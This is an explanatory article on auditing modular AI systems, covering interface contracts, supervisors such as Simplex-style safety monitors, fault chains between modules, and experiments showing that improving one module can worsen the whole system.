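# Auditing modular AI systems and their supervisory components for faults

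## What is a modular AI system, and what does its supervisor do?

A modular AI system consists of several parts, or modules, that engineers can build and test separately. Each module has its own task, inputs and outputs. Many self-driving cars, delivery robots and assistants based on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) are modular. In a monolithic system, by contrast, one trained model turns inputs directly into final outputs, with nothing in between that an outsider could inspect.

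An interface is the point where one module's output becomes another module's input. It has a format (a number, an image, a paragraph of text), a meaning (metres or feet) and a timing (ten times a second, or once per request). Many modular systems also contain a supervisor, a component that directs other modules, selects among their outputs or overrides them. A supervisor can have defects too, so an auditor has to examine the supervisor and the interfaces as well as the modules. The faults considered here are accidental. Deliberate attacks and models that deceive their developers raise separate problems.

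How finely to divide a system is partly a matter of choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which gives standard definitions for the field, describes a system as a set of interacting components, each itself a system. The division stops at a component whose inner structure nobody can discern or needs to know. In AI systems it often stops at a neural network, because engineers can measure what the network does but cannot directly see how it works.

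### Two examples

A hypothetical example is a small robot that carries parcels through an office building. Its distance estimator is a neural network that takes camera images and outputs the distance, in metres, to the nearest obstacle ahead. Its route planner takes that distance, a map and a destination, and outputs a direction and a speed of up to 1.5 metres per second. A supervisor receives the distance and the speed and can order a stop. This is a small version of the usual layout. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical autonomous machine as a group of sensors, decision and control logic, communications, and actuators such as motors and brakes.

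A language-model system might receive a request for a study of bicycle accidents in a city. One component, the orchestrator, splits the request into parts and assigns these to other modules. A researcher finds the accident records, a coder writes a program that computes the trends, and a checker examines the results. Each of these modules is an agent, meaning a language model with instructions for its role and access to tools such as web search or a command line. The interfaces are mostly prose, since the orchestrator sends out written instructions and receives written reports.

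In *MadAgents*, Plehn, Schiller and Schmal (2026) describe a modular AI system they built for physicists who use MadGraph, a program that simulates particle collisions. An orchestrator assigns work to agents that operate MadGraph, write scripts, draw plots or search the web, and a reviewer checks plans and results. The working agents receive only their own instructions and the record of their own work. In one demonstration, the MadGraph agent installed the program and reported that it would not start because a small software package was missing. The scripting agent then installed the package, and the reviewer approved the step.

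The robot's engineers choose its modules before it leaves the workshop, but an orchestrator may choose which modules to use for each request. An auditor of such a system therefore cannot simply ask for a list of modules. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well orchestrators delegate, makes three types of agent available (a coder, an explorer that only reads, and a planner) and includes guidance on how many to launch. For example, three independent monthly summaries call for three coders in parallel.

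### Three kinds of supervisor

An orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to modules. The simplest kind is a router, which sends each request to a single module. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the agents under an orchestrator generally cannot see the full task, so a poor division of the work affects everything downstream. If the orchestrator's instructions to the coder omit the fact that the accident records cover only part of the city, the coder has no way to find out.

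An arbiter chooses between, or combines, the conflicting outputs of several modules. Suppose the delivery robot had a second distance estimator, using sonar, that gave 1 metre when the camera gave 6 metres. An arbiter that averaged the two would pass on 3.5 metres, which could be badly wrong. An arbiter that always took the smaller number would guard against overestimates, but the robot would halt whenever the sonar picked up a stray echo. Arbiters can also select among whole behaviours. In arbitration graphs, a method for robot decision-making, each behaviour module has set conditions for when it applies, and an arbitrator picks one module and requests a command from it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) adds a check on each command before the robot carries it out, and fallback options for commands that fail the check.

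A switching supervisor monitors a module that nobody has shown to be safe and transfers control to a trusted fallback when danger is near. The delivery robot has this kind of supervisor, and its fallback is a full stop. Engineers call the standard design the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines which of the two is in charge. The safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, even if the system can't do its job in the meantime, as when the robot stops and delivers no parcels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between the controllers fundamental.

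The monitoring can take little computing time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) applied the Simplex design to mobile robots and let the supervisor choose among several safe controllers. Its decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle. They report that the robot stayed safe while they deliberately introduced faults.

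The three kinds differ mainly in when they act. An orchestrator acts before a module starts work, an arbiter acts once there are outputs to compare, and a switching supervisor acts while the module is running. Real components can mix these roles, and a component's name does not settle which role it has. The checker in the bicycle study may not be a supervisor, though it looks like one. In MadAgents, the reviewer returns its judgement to the orchestrator, which may then revise the step or the plan, so the orchestrator keeps the authority. If the checker could block the study and return "no reliable answer" in its place, it would be a switching supervisor.

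Some modular systems have no supervisor. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a suite for testing systems of language-model agents, distinguishes four types of cooperation. In planning, a dedicated agent, the orchestrator, divides and assigns the work. In coordination, debate and correction, agents can exchange messages, compare candidate solutions or refine a shared one without any component in charge, although a component that picks the winner of a debate acts as its arbiter.

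### From monolithic to modular

Few systems are fully modular or fully monolithic, and driving shows the range best. The National Academies reproduce a typical modular design for an autonomous vehicle, in which eight vision components, each for a particular sensor or detection task, feed modules that fuse their outputs and locate the car, followed by planning and control. Monolithic driving systems are usually called "end-to-end". According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the British company Wayve trained a single neural network to handle the entire driving task. Tesla moved in the same direction and scrapped its older modular code. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular approach was much easier to debug, but that writing human values into code was really difficult.

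Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a middle case. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that Waymo trains jointly, so the signal that corrects the model's mistakes flows back through all of them. The components pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that the network has learned to use but people can't read directly. They also output objects and road features in a structured form that other software can check, which lets an inspector examine a stage between camera and steering. But because the components pass embeddings alongside this structured output, correct output does not prove that the car's path depended on it. Joint training also makes the components harder to define as separate modules, since a round of training can change every component, and a test result for one of them may then be out of date.

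Eight months later, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismissed the industry's early practice of using one model for pedestrians, another for cars and another for traffic lights as "modular spaghetti" and favoured fewer, larger models. It also rejected the pure end-to-end design, and described a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), one of its vice presidents said that single end-to-end systems introduce risks, and he was talking about competitors' products. Whether a modular system is easier to show safe is a separate question.

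Language-model systems are hard to place on this scale for a different reason. Plehn and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.1, for every agent in their demonstrations except a minor one that keeps the plan up to date. *Magentic-One* (2024), an earlier system with an orchestrator over web, file, coding and terminal agents, likewise distinguishes most of its agents by their instructions and tools. The interfaces in such a system are modular, since an auditor can read every message between the orchestrator and the coder. But the orchestrator, the coder and the checker may share one set of learned weights and any defects in them, which makes the system close to monolithic in its origins. A system can therefore have visible interfaces without independent modules, or the reverse.

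Modular systems also differ in how much of the system is AI. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". The delivery robot is near the perception end if its planner and supervisor are conventional programs. In the bicycle study, nearly every component is a language model, regardless of how many components there are.

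### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues give distinct meanings to the words fault, error and failure, which are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's total state, internal or visible from outside, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error.

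Suppose the images used to train the robot's distance estimator contained almost no glass doors, so the network misjudges glass. That defect is a fault. It is dormant while the robot meets only wooden doors. Then the robot meets a glass door 1 metre ahead, and the network calculates the distance to the wall behind it, 6 metres away. The fault is now active, and the wrong value inside the network is an error. When the estimator sends out "6 metres", it has failed, because its output at the interface is wrong.

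The robot as a whole has not failed yet. For the planner, the wrong distance is an external fault, and it causes an error there too, a stretch of free floor that does not exist. The planner keeps the speed at 1.5 metres per second. The supervisor receives the same distance of 6 metres and does not order a stop. The robot then hits the door, which is a failure of the robot as a whole.

The chain can repeat through any number of modules. Reid and colleagues describe an invented factory in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then does its own arithmetic correctly but orders materials for the larger number.

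An error does not always lead to a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, that depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, and on its behaviour. A redundant sensor, such as a sonar with its own line to the brakes, would have stopped the robot. Behaviour matters because the system may never use the faulty part of its state. If the route had turned left before the glass door, the wrong distance would have done no harm, and the robot's records would have shown an ordinary delivery. A system can therefore run for a long time without accidents even though its faults have already been active many times.

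Identifying the fault also takes judgement. An engineer could blame the missing images, the choice of a camera for a building full of glass, or the planner and supervisor's dependence on the same reading. Each answer suggests a different repair. Some defects, called interaction faults, lie in how the modules are combined, and they can set off the same chain even when every module meets its own specification.

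### Testing, verification and audit

Testing means running a system on some cases and examining the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that he knew of an exception, a function with a finite set of inputs that can all be tried. The robot's supervisor might be such a function. If it distinguishes 100 distances and 16 speeds and keeps no memory, there are 1,600 cases, and a computer can run them all in moments. The distance estimator has too many possible inputs for this, since even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number of more than 24,000 digits. Ma and colleagues note that language models often give different outputs for the same input, so a model that passes a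 test may later fail the same test.

Verification, in the strict sense, is a proof about a mathematical model of the system. Let *v* be the robot's top speed, *a* the weakest deceleration its brakes provide, and *τ* the longest delay before the brakes act. The supervisor orders a stop when the reported distance falls to

*D* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*).

The robot travels at most *vτ* before the brakes act and at most *v*²/(2*a*) while it slows down, so it stops within *D* of where the distance reached the threshold. With a speed of 1.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, *D* is 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres. The proof covers every speed up to the maximum and every stationary obstacle that first comes into view beyond *D*, which no list of test cases could do. It also assumes that the reported distance never exceeds the true one. At the glass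 door the reported distance does exceed the true one, so the robot crashes even though the proof is valid.

Nobody can at present prove an assumption like that about a large vision network. The National Academies explain that engineers lack a way to specify formally what it means for an image to contain a car, and that the existing proof methods cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Checks on learned components therefore fall back on testing. (The National Academies, like many engineering standards, use "verification" more broadly, for any check that a system meets its specification, tests included. They contrast it with validation, which asks whether the specified system was the right one to build.)

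An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robot, the claim might be that it will not hit people or doors in a particular building. The argument would have to show how the stopping proof, the brake measurements and the estimator's test results together support that claim.

An audit examines whether the evidence supports the safety claim, and is done by someone able to disagree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the companies that build the most capable AI systems, defines it as rigorous verification of a developer's claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. A team inside the company can also have some independence. The National Academies recommend that the team that checks a learned component be separate from the team that built it, and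 collect its own data. For the delivery robot, a separate team might have photographed the actual building and found the glass doors. An outside auditor can be more independent, since no manager at the company can overrule an unwelcome finding.

Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against what they call abstraction errors, such as judging a whole system by an evaluation of one component in isolation. An auditor would make this mistake by taking a high score for the distance estimator as proof that the robot stops in time.

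## Why can every module pass its checks while the system fails?

Good test reports for every module show that the system works only if several premises are true, and any of them can be false even when every module has passed all its tests. Each module must have a specification that settles whether an output is correct for every input the module may receive, and the module must always meet that specification. Each module must deliver what the next one needs. The modules must not affect each other in ways that the specifications leave out. If two modules rely on each other, the argument that they work must not be circular.

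### Contracts

A module's contract consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. Abadi and Lamport (1995) explain in *Conjoining Specifications* that the assumption is necessary because no component behaves as intended if its surroundings are hostile enough. A digital circuit, for example, is designed for input lines that each carry a 0 or a 1. If the voltage on a line is halfway between the two, the output may be anything, so the circuit's specification has to exclude such inputs.

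Suppose module M guarantees *G*₁ under assumption *A*₁, module N guarantees *G*₂ under assumption *A*₂, and M's output is N's input. If *G*₁ implies *A*₂, the chain guarantees *G*₂ under *A*₁, because *A*₁ gives *G*₁, *G*₁ gives *A*₂, and *A*₂ gives *G*₂. The argument doesn't require looking inside either module, and the same step can add a third module to the chain.

In the delivery robot, N could be the supervisor. Its stopping proof assumes that the reported distance never exceeds the true one (*A*₂), and it guarantees that the robot stops in time (*G*₂). M is the distance estimator, and its guarantee has to be *A*₂. The estimator's own assumption, *A*₁, might realistically be that the lens is clean, the corridor is lit and nothing ahead is made of glass. Together, the two contracts guarantee a safe stop in any building where *A*₁ is true. In a building with glass doors, the robot can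 crash even though neither module has broken its contract. The mistake was to use the robot in a building that violates *A*₁, and anyone who had read the estimator's contract could have foreseen the problem.

### Two modules that rely on each other

The chain of guarantees needs a starting point, and many systems contain a loop. Suppose a new version of the estimator measures distance by comparing successive images, which works only at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. The planner is guaranteed to stay within that limit only while the distances it receives are accurate. Each module's guarantee is now the other's assumption. Both guarantees still hold if the robot is moving too fast and its distances are wrong, because neither module's assumption is met. They therefore don't prove that the speed is low or the distances are accurate.

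Abadi and Lamport give an example in which circular reasoning works for one property and fails for another. Two programs control one number each, *c* and *d*, and both numbers start at 0. The first program repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the second copies *c* into *d*. The first guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, the second guarantees the same with *c* and *d* swapped, and together they keep both numbers at 0. The first also guarantees that *c* will eventually be 1 if *d* will eventually be 1, and the second guarantees the same with *c* and *d* swapped. But nothing ever sets either number to 1, so both stay at 0 forever.

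"Always 0" is a safety property, meaning that any violation must happen at a particular moment. If either number ever changed, one program would have to change its number first, while the other number was still 0. That program would have broken its guarantee before its assumption failed, which its contract rules out. Violations of "eventually 1" don't happen at a particular moment, and Abadi and Lamport call them "sins of omission".

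The fix is to strengthen each contract so that, as Abadi and Lamport put it, the guarantee remains true at least one step longer than the assumption. An engineer can then argue by induction over time. The robot starts at rest with a correct distance. If all speeds were low and all distances accurate up to step *n*, the planner's contract guarantees a low speed at step *n* + 1, and the estimator's contract guarantees an accurate distance at that step. Both properties therefore hold at every step. In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin prove a general version for safety properties, provided each guarantee constrains a different process.

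An auditor who finds a loop between two modules should therefore ask whether each module's output depends only on what the other sent earlier. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which deals with computer networks, makes time an explicit variable in the contracts, so nobody has to decide which component comes first. If a circular proof fails, the system may still be safe. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several circular rules, though sound, cannot prove every true property of a system.

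Language-model agents can get stuck like the two copying programs. Suppose the researcher in the bicycle study waits to hear which columns of data the coder needs, while the coder waits to see which columns the researcher has found. Each would do its part if the other went first, so the study never starts.

### When a guarantee does not match the next assumption

Suppose the specification for the robot's estimator allows errors of up to 5 percent of the true distance. The route planner marks each obstacle on its map with a margin of 1 metre, because its designers assumed no distance would be wrong by more than that. At 10 metres the estimator can be wrong by 0.5 metres, and both modules pass their tests, separately and together. At 40 metres it can be wrong by 2 metres. The estimator still meets its specification and the planner still correctly handles every input its designers allowed for,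 but the robot may turn into a side corridor blocked by a parked trolley.

In contract terms, the guarantee is an error of at most 0.05*d* at a distance *d*, and the planner's assumption is an error of at most 1 metre. The guarantee implies the assumption only up to 20 metres. Further tests of either module alone would not reveal this mismatch, and neither would tests of the whole robot in a building whose longest corridor is 18 metres. Comparing the two statements would reveal it quickly, but only if both are written down, and the planner's margin may exist only as a number in its code.

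NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander to a mismatch of this kind in December 1999. The lander had sensors to detect touchdown so that its software could shut off the descent engines. Engineers knew that the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the ground. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software probably registered this signal as a touchdown, then shut down the engines as soon as it began to act on the sensor data, at an altitude of 40 metres. The lander would then have fallen and hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

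The sensors behaved as their engineers expected, and the software responded to a touchdown signal as its programmers intended. But the sensors signalled at leg deployment as well as at touchdown, and the software was designed for a signal only at touchdown. The engineers had required the software to ignore false signals, but the requirement did not describe the ones from the legs, and according to Dr. Dobb's it never reached the specification the programmers worked from.

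A test of the assembled lander could have exposed the mismatch. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that no software, subsystem or system test plan required a check for immunity to brief false signals. Engineers also did not repeat the full leg-deployment test after correcting the wiring.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes several other causes as plausible. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists some of them, including a loss of control and terrain the lander wasn't designed to handle. But the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that a software flaw was almost certainly to blame.

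Among language-model agents, such assumptions are usually unwritten. Reid and colleagues list acting on wrong assumptions about what other agents know as one failure mode, and they warn that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

### Accuracy is not a guarantee

Learned modules rarely have guarantees that hold for every permitted input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates why by contrasting a program that computes taxes with one that writes captions for photographs. The tax program has separate parts for income, deductions and the final report, and each part's output is either right or wrong for its input. One wrong result for a valid input is a bug, and nobody would accept a program that got 98 percent of tax returns right. No rule determines whether a caption is right, and human judges may disagree about which caption is good. Engineers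 use machine learning for captions because they can't write the specification. Instead, they measure accuracy, the share of test examples on which the output was acceptable.

An accuracy of 99 percent can't replace the guarantee *G*₁ in a chain of contracts. It doesn't identify which inputs fall in the other 1 percent, so it doesn't establish the next module's assumption *A*₂ for any particular input.

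Without specifications, repairing one module can make the whole system's output worse. The captioning program that Kästner and colleagues discuss has three learned modules. A detector lists the objects in a picture, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker picks one of them. For one picture, the program wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the detector's list by hand, the program produced a worse caption, which described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the correction gave the glasses more weight, and that the language model found glasses more plausible on a person than on a bear. In the tax program, by contrast, repairing one part could at most expose a bug already present in another.

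They see learned modules as partly similar to other software. Most ordinary programs also have informal and incomplete specifications, or no written ones, and engineers still combine them successfully. But if a dispute arises about an ordinary program, its engineers can usually work out what it should have done, while there may be no answer to what a caption should have said.

### Interactions outside the interfaces

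Contracts between modules cover only what passes through the interfaces. Telephone engineers ran into this limit in the early 1990s, when they were adding many new features to the network. Call forwarding sends a call to another number if the line is busy. Call waiting tells the person on a busy line that someone else is calling. Each feature works by itself, but they conflict when a line has both, because each handles the same incoming call differently. Engineers called this the feature interaction problem.

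Kästner and colleagues give an example from WordPress, a program for publishing blogs. One plug-in replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the second plug-in runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a face, and the weather report never appears. Better contracts would not easily help, because if both plug-ins assumed an untouched blog post, nobody could use them together, and if each had to allow for any change another might make, it could guarantee almost nothing.

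Modules can also interact through the physical world. Kästner and colleagues quote the software engineer Michael Jackson as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality." For example, if separate controllers run the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows in a house, the fan may blow the warm air out of an open window even though the controllers exchange no messages. To specify what each controller does to the room temperature, an engineer would need to know the physics of the airflow, the layout of the house and the behaviour of the other devices.

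A shared resource has the same effect. The stopping proof for the delivery robot assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act, which gives a stopping distance of 1.05 metres. Suppose the planner and the supervisor run on the same processor, and a complicated route keeps it so busy that the delay grows to 0.5 seconds. The robot then travels 0.75 metres before the brakes act and another 0.75 metres while braking, for a total of 1.5 metres. If neither module's specification mentions processor time, both modules can meet their specifications while the robot hits the wall.

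Designers can prevent some interactions by isolating modules, as Android does by keeping apps from reading each other's files. They can also decide in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, when several parts of a car output different target speeds, an arbiter can select the lowest. Kästner and colleagues consider this kind of design more promising for learned modules than better specifications. They also point out that most WordPress plug-ins work well together, even though nobody has analysed all the combinations.

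### Adding up the accuracies

If the modules have accuracies but no guarantees, an auditor may try to combine the accuracies to estimate how often the whole system is right. In a chain of four modules, for example, each might be right 99 percent of the time, and any error might ruin the result. If the errors are independent, the system is right about 96 percent of the time (0.99<sup>4</sup>). With eighteen modules, the figure falls to about 83 percent.

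Errors are often not independent, because a dark corridor, for example, may affect several modules at once. Even so, the chance that at least one of the four modules makes an error can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 4 percent. The system fails that often if no two modules ever make an error on the same occasion, but only 1 percent of the time if their errors always coincide. Coinciding errors help here only because one error is enough to make the system fail, and they are harmful between a module and a supervisor that is supposed to catch its mistakes.

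Even the 4 percent bound depends on how the engineers measured the accuracies. Suppose the checker in the bicycle study is one of the four modules. It judged 99 percent of a set of reports written by people correctly, but it misjudges 10 percent of the reports that the coder sends. The bound is then 3 × 1 + 10 = 13 percent, and the engineers could not tell this from the four modules' test results.

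*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about human oversight of AI agents, gives a condition that avoids this error. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier steps were correct, then all *n* steps are correct with probability at least *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The errors need not be independent. To measure *p* for a module in a chain, an engineer has to run it on the actual output of the modules before it, because a separate set of test data may give a different value.

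A module's test results can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. TaxiNet is a neural network that uses pictures of an airport taxiway to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline and how far it is turned away from that line (its heading). Boeing developed an experimental aircraft system around the network. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that the network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 percent of bright pictures and 53.87 percent of dark ones.

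They then calculated the risk for the whole system over 40 time steps, assuming the aircraft was at least 90 percent likely to start straight and on the line. If the light stayed bright, the chance of straying too far from the centreline was at most 3.0 percent. In the dark, it was as high as 55.1 percent. When they pooled the pictures from all lighting conditions, they got 30.7 percent, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

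The result for bright light also shows that treating every error as fatal can be much too pessimistic. If one wrong heading ruined the run and the errors were independent, the aircraft's probability of completing 40 steps would be 0.9125<sup>40</sup>, or less than 3 percent. Watson and colleagues calculated that it completes them at least 97 percent of the time. The controller gets a new estimate at every step, so it can correct the effect of an earlier mistake. A system may therefore be far more reliable than its least accurate module, and an auditor cannot determine whether it is from the modules' accuracies alone.

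### How many combinations are there?

The obvious response is to test combinations of modules, but there are many of them. Kästner and colleagues mention Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which contained 18 learned models. Eighteen models form 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs and 18 × 17 × 16 / 6 = 816 triples. At an hour per test, one tester would need about four working weeks for the pairs and another twenty for the triples. There are 262,125 possible groups of two or more models. If the order of two modules matters, as it does for the plug-ins, each pair needs two tests.

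Most of these groups are probably harmless, but a diagram of the interfaces is not enough to find the harmful ones, since the heating and the windows have no interface between them. It helps to look for what the modules share. Kästner and colleagues suggest listing each component's goals and the resources it uses, then inspecting the pairs that overlap. Engineers commonly inspect pairs by hand this way, and in the 1990s researchers held competitions to find interactions in written requirements. Experiments are needed to determine how often interactions between learned modules cause failures.

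### Where contracts still work

Contracts make modular reasoning possible where engineers can state and check them. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using contracts for systems that contain neural networks, and noted that the main difficulty is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used a computer to find the assumption. They separated the TaxiNet system's controller and aircraft motion, which they could model exactly as a finite set of states, from its camera and network, which they could not. The aircraft had to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

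They first checked the controller assuming every estimate was correct, and found no errors. Then they assumed the network could output anything. Their program looked for sequences of estimates that would endanger the aircraft and worked backwards to the last point at which a different estimate could have prevented the danger. Removing these sequences left the weakest assumption, which allows every network behaviour that keeps the aircraft safe and no others. In effect, they had calculated *A*₂ from the rest of the system.

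The calculation was manageable even with the network's output divided into 303 possible values. The model of the controller and the aircraft then had 92,709 states, while an assumption that referred only to the estimates had 301. The calculation took less than a minute and a half on a laptop.

The weakest assumption also separates harmless errors from dangerous ones, which an accuracy figure does not. In the simplest version, there are nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and turned further to the right. Three estimates are then acceptable because they make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong. The other six could lead to an accident. Engineers can test the network against this requirement even if they can't prove that the network always meets it.

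Because such a proof is infeasible for a large vision network, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the network's estimates against the assumption while the aircraft is moving. The monitor usually has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to use a stricter assumption about the estimates alone. In their model the monitored system was always safe, but on a long enough run the network would almost certainly violate the assumption and the monitor would have to intervene. The probability of a violation rose more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Collins Aerospace reports a demonstration on a Boeing taxiing system in which a monitor intervened after the team simulated a defect in a learned component.

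This kind of contract does not measure the danger when the network violates the assumption, so Watson and colleagues included probabilities. They divide a journey into stretches, each with its own lighting. For each stretch, they show that if the aircraft's likely starting positions satisfy a condition *φ*, then the chance of an error is at most *ε* and, if there is no error, the likely final positions satisfy a condition *ψ*.

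These statements can be chained over time, much as ordinary contracts can be chained from module to module. If *ψ* implies the starting condition of the next stretch, whose error bound is *ε*′, the chance of an error over the two stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)(1 − *ε*′). If every kind of stretch has the same *φ* as its starting and final condition and the same bound *ε*, the chance of an error over *k* stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a bound of 1 percent per stretch, the chance of an error over ten stretches is at most 9.6 percent.

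Watson and colleagues also applied their analysis to a simulated model racing car. Its worst-case chance of failure was 6.9 percent on four right turns in a row and 33.8 percent on four left turns. They suggest a designer might accept the car for a clockwise track but rework it before using it on an anticlockwise one.

The bounds depend on an expert listing the conditions the system will meet and supplying representative images for each. If fog is not on the list, the bounds do not cover it. The model also draws each estimate separately at random, given the aircraft's position and the lighting, so in the model one mistake does not make the same mistake more likely a moment later. But a smear on the lens could cause the same error for the whole journey.

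## What have experiments found about faults between modules?

An early experiment on faults between learned modules produced the caption about a teddy bear on a computer, which got worse after researchers corrected the list of detected objects. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) wanted to know which of the captioning program's three modules its designers should improve first. For 1,000 pictures, they paid online workers to correct a module's output by hand, fed the corrected output to the next module, and asked workers to rate the resulting captions. This avoided the large amount of engineering needed to build a better version of each module.

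| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had assumed was the module to improve. Correcting the activities in the detector's list (words such as "holding") lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 percentage points. The language model often could not fit the right activity into a sensible sentence, and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The drop amounts to seven pictures and could be chance, but adding the activity corrections to the object corrections also lowered the result, from 69.1 to 68.0 percent.

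On average, the interactions were small. Correcting the modules one at a time gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, which add up to 27.5, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. But a correct input had clearly spoiled some captions, so a designer who looked only at these totals could wrongly conclude that the modules hardly affect each other.

The workers' corrections changed a module's input without the module being retrained. Engineers who improve a detector would normally retrain the modules that use its output, and retraining might remove the problem.

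### Improvements that make the system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that retraining does not always stop an improvement to one module from making another worse. They call a change to a module a self-defeating improvement if it lowers that module's error on its own test, but some module that depends on it has a higher error on its own test than before the change, even after retraining.

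To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream module's avoidable error into three parts. Let *R*₀ be the lowest error that any method could achieve on the downstream task, and *R*₁ the lowest that any model could achieve using *v*'s output. Let *R*₂ be the lowest that the engineers' chosen type of model could achieve with that output, and *R*₃ the error of the model they actually trained. Then

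*R*₃ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*R*₃ − *R*₂).

The first difference is the upstream error, which grows if *v*′ discards something the downstream task needs. For example, a network that becomes better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which is useless to a module that has to tell breeds apart. The second is the downstream approximation error, which grows if the new output is more accurate but its pattern is too complicated for the downstream model to use (for example, if the model can only separate two classes with a straight line). The third is the downstream estimation error, which grows if the downstream model could use the new output but would need more training examples than it has.

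A module that takes input from two others can also perform worse after one of them is improved, because their errors may have cancelled out. Suppose an arbiter in the delivery robot averages a camera reading that is 1 metre too short and a sonar reading that is 1 metre too long. The average is correct, but if engineers repair only the camera, it becomes half a metre too long and the robot brakes too late. Retraining the arbiter would fix this simple case, but Wu and colleagues construct others that retraining does not fix, because the improved module no longer passes on information that the downstream module had been using.

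They also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. The system estimates distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, the disparity *d*, gives its distance as *C*/*d*, where *C* is a constant of the cameras. The same error in disparity changes the estimated distance much more for distant objects. If *C* were 400, reducing the disparity from 40 to 39 would increase the estimate from 10 to 10.3 metres, while reducing it from 10 to 9 would increase the estimate from 40 to 44.4 metres.

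Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the disparity network. The first minimised error in distance, which gave more weight to distant objects. The second minimised error in disparity, which was also the test measure. The second version counted as the improvement because its average test error was lower, 1.21 against 1.28, but it was less accurate than the first beyond 20 metres and more accurate only within that range.

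They then trained car detectors on the output of each version and scored them by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With the improved network, the score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for the Point-RCNN detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 for the Frustum PointNet detector. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to upstream error, because the improved network was less accurate at relatively long distances, where most cars are.

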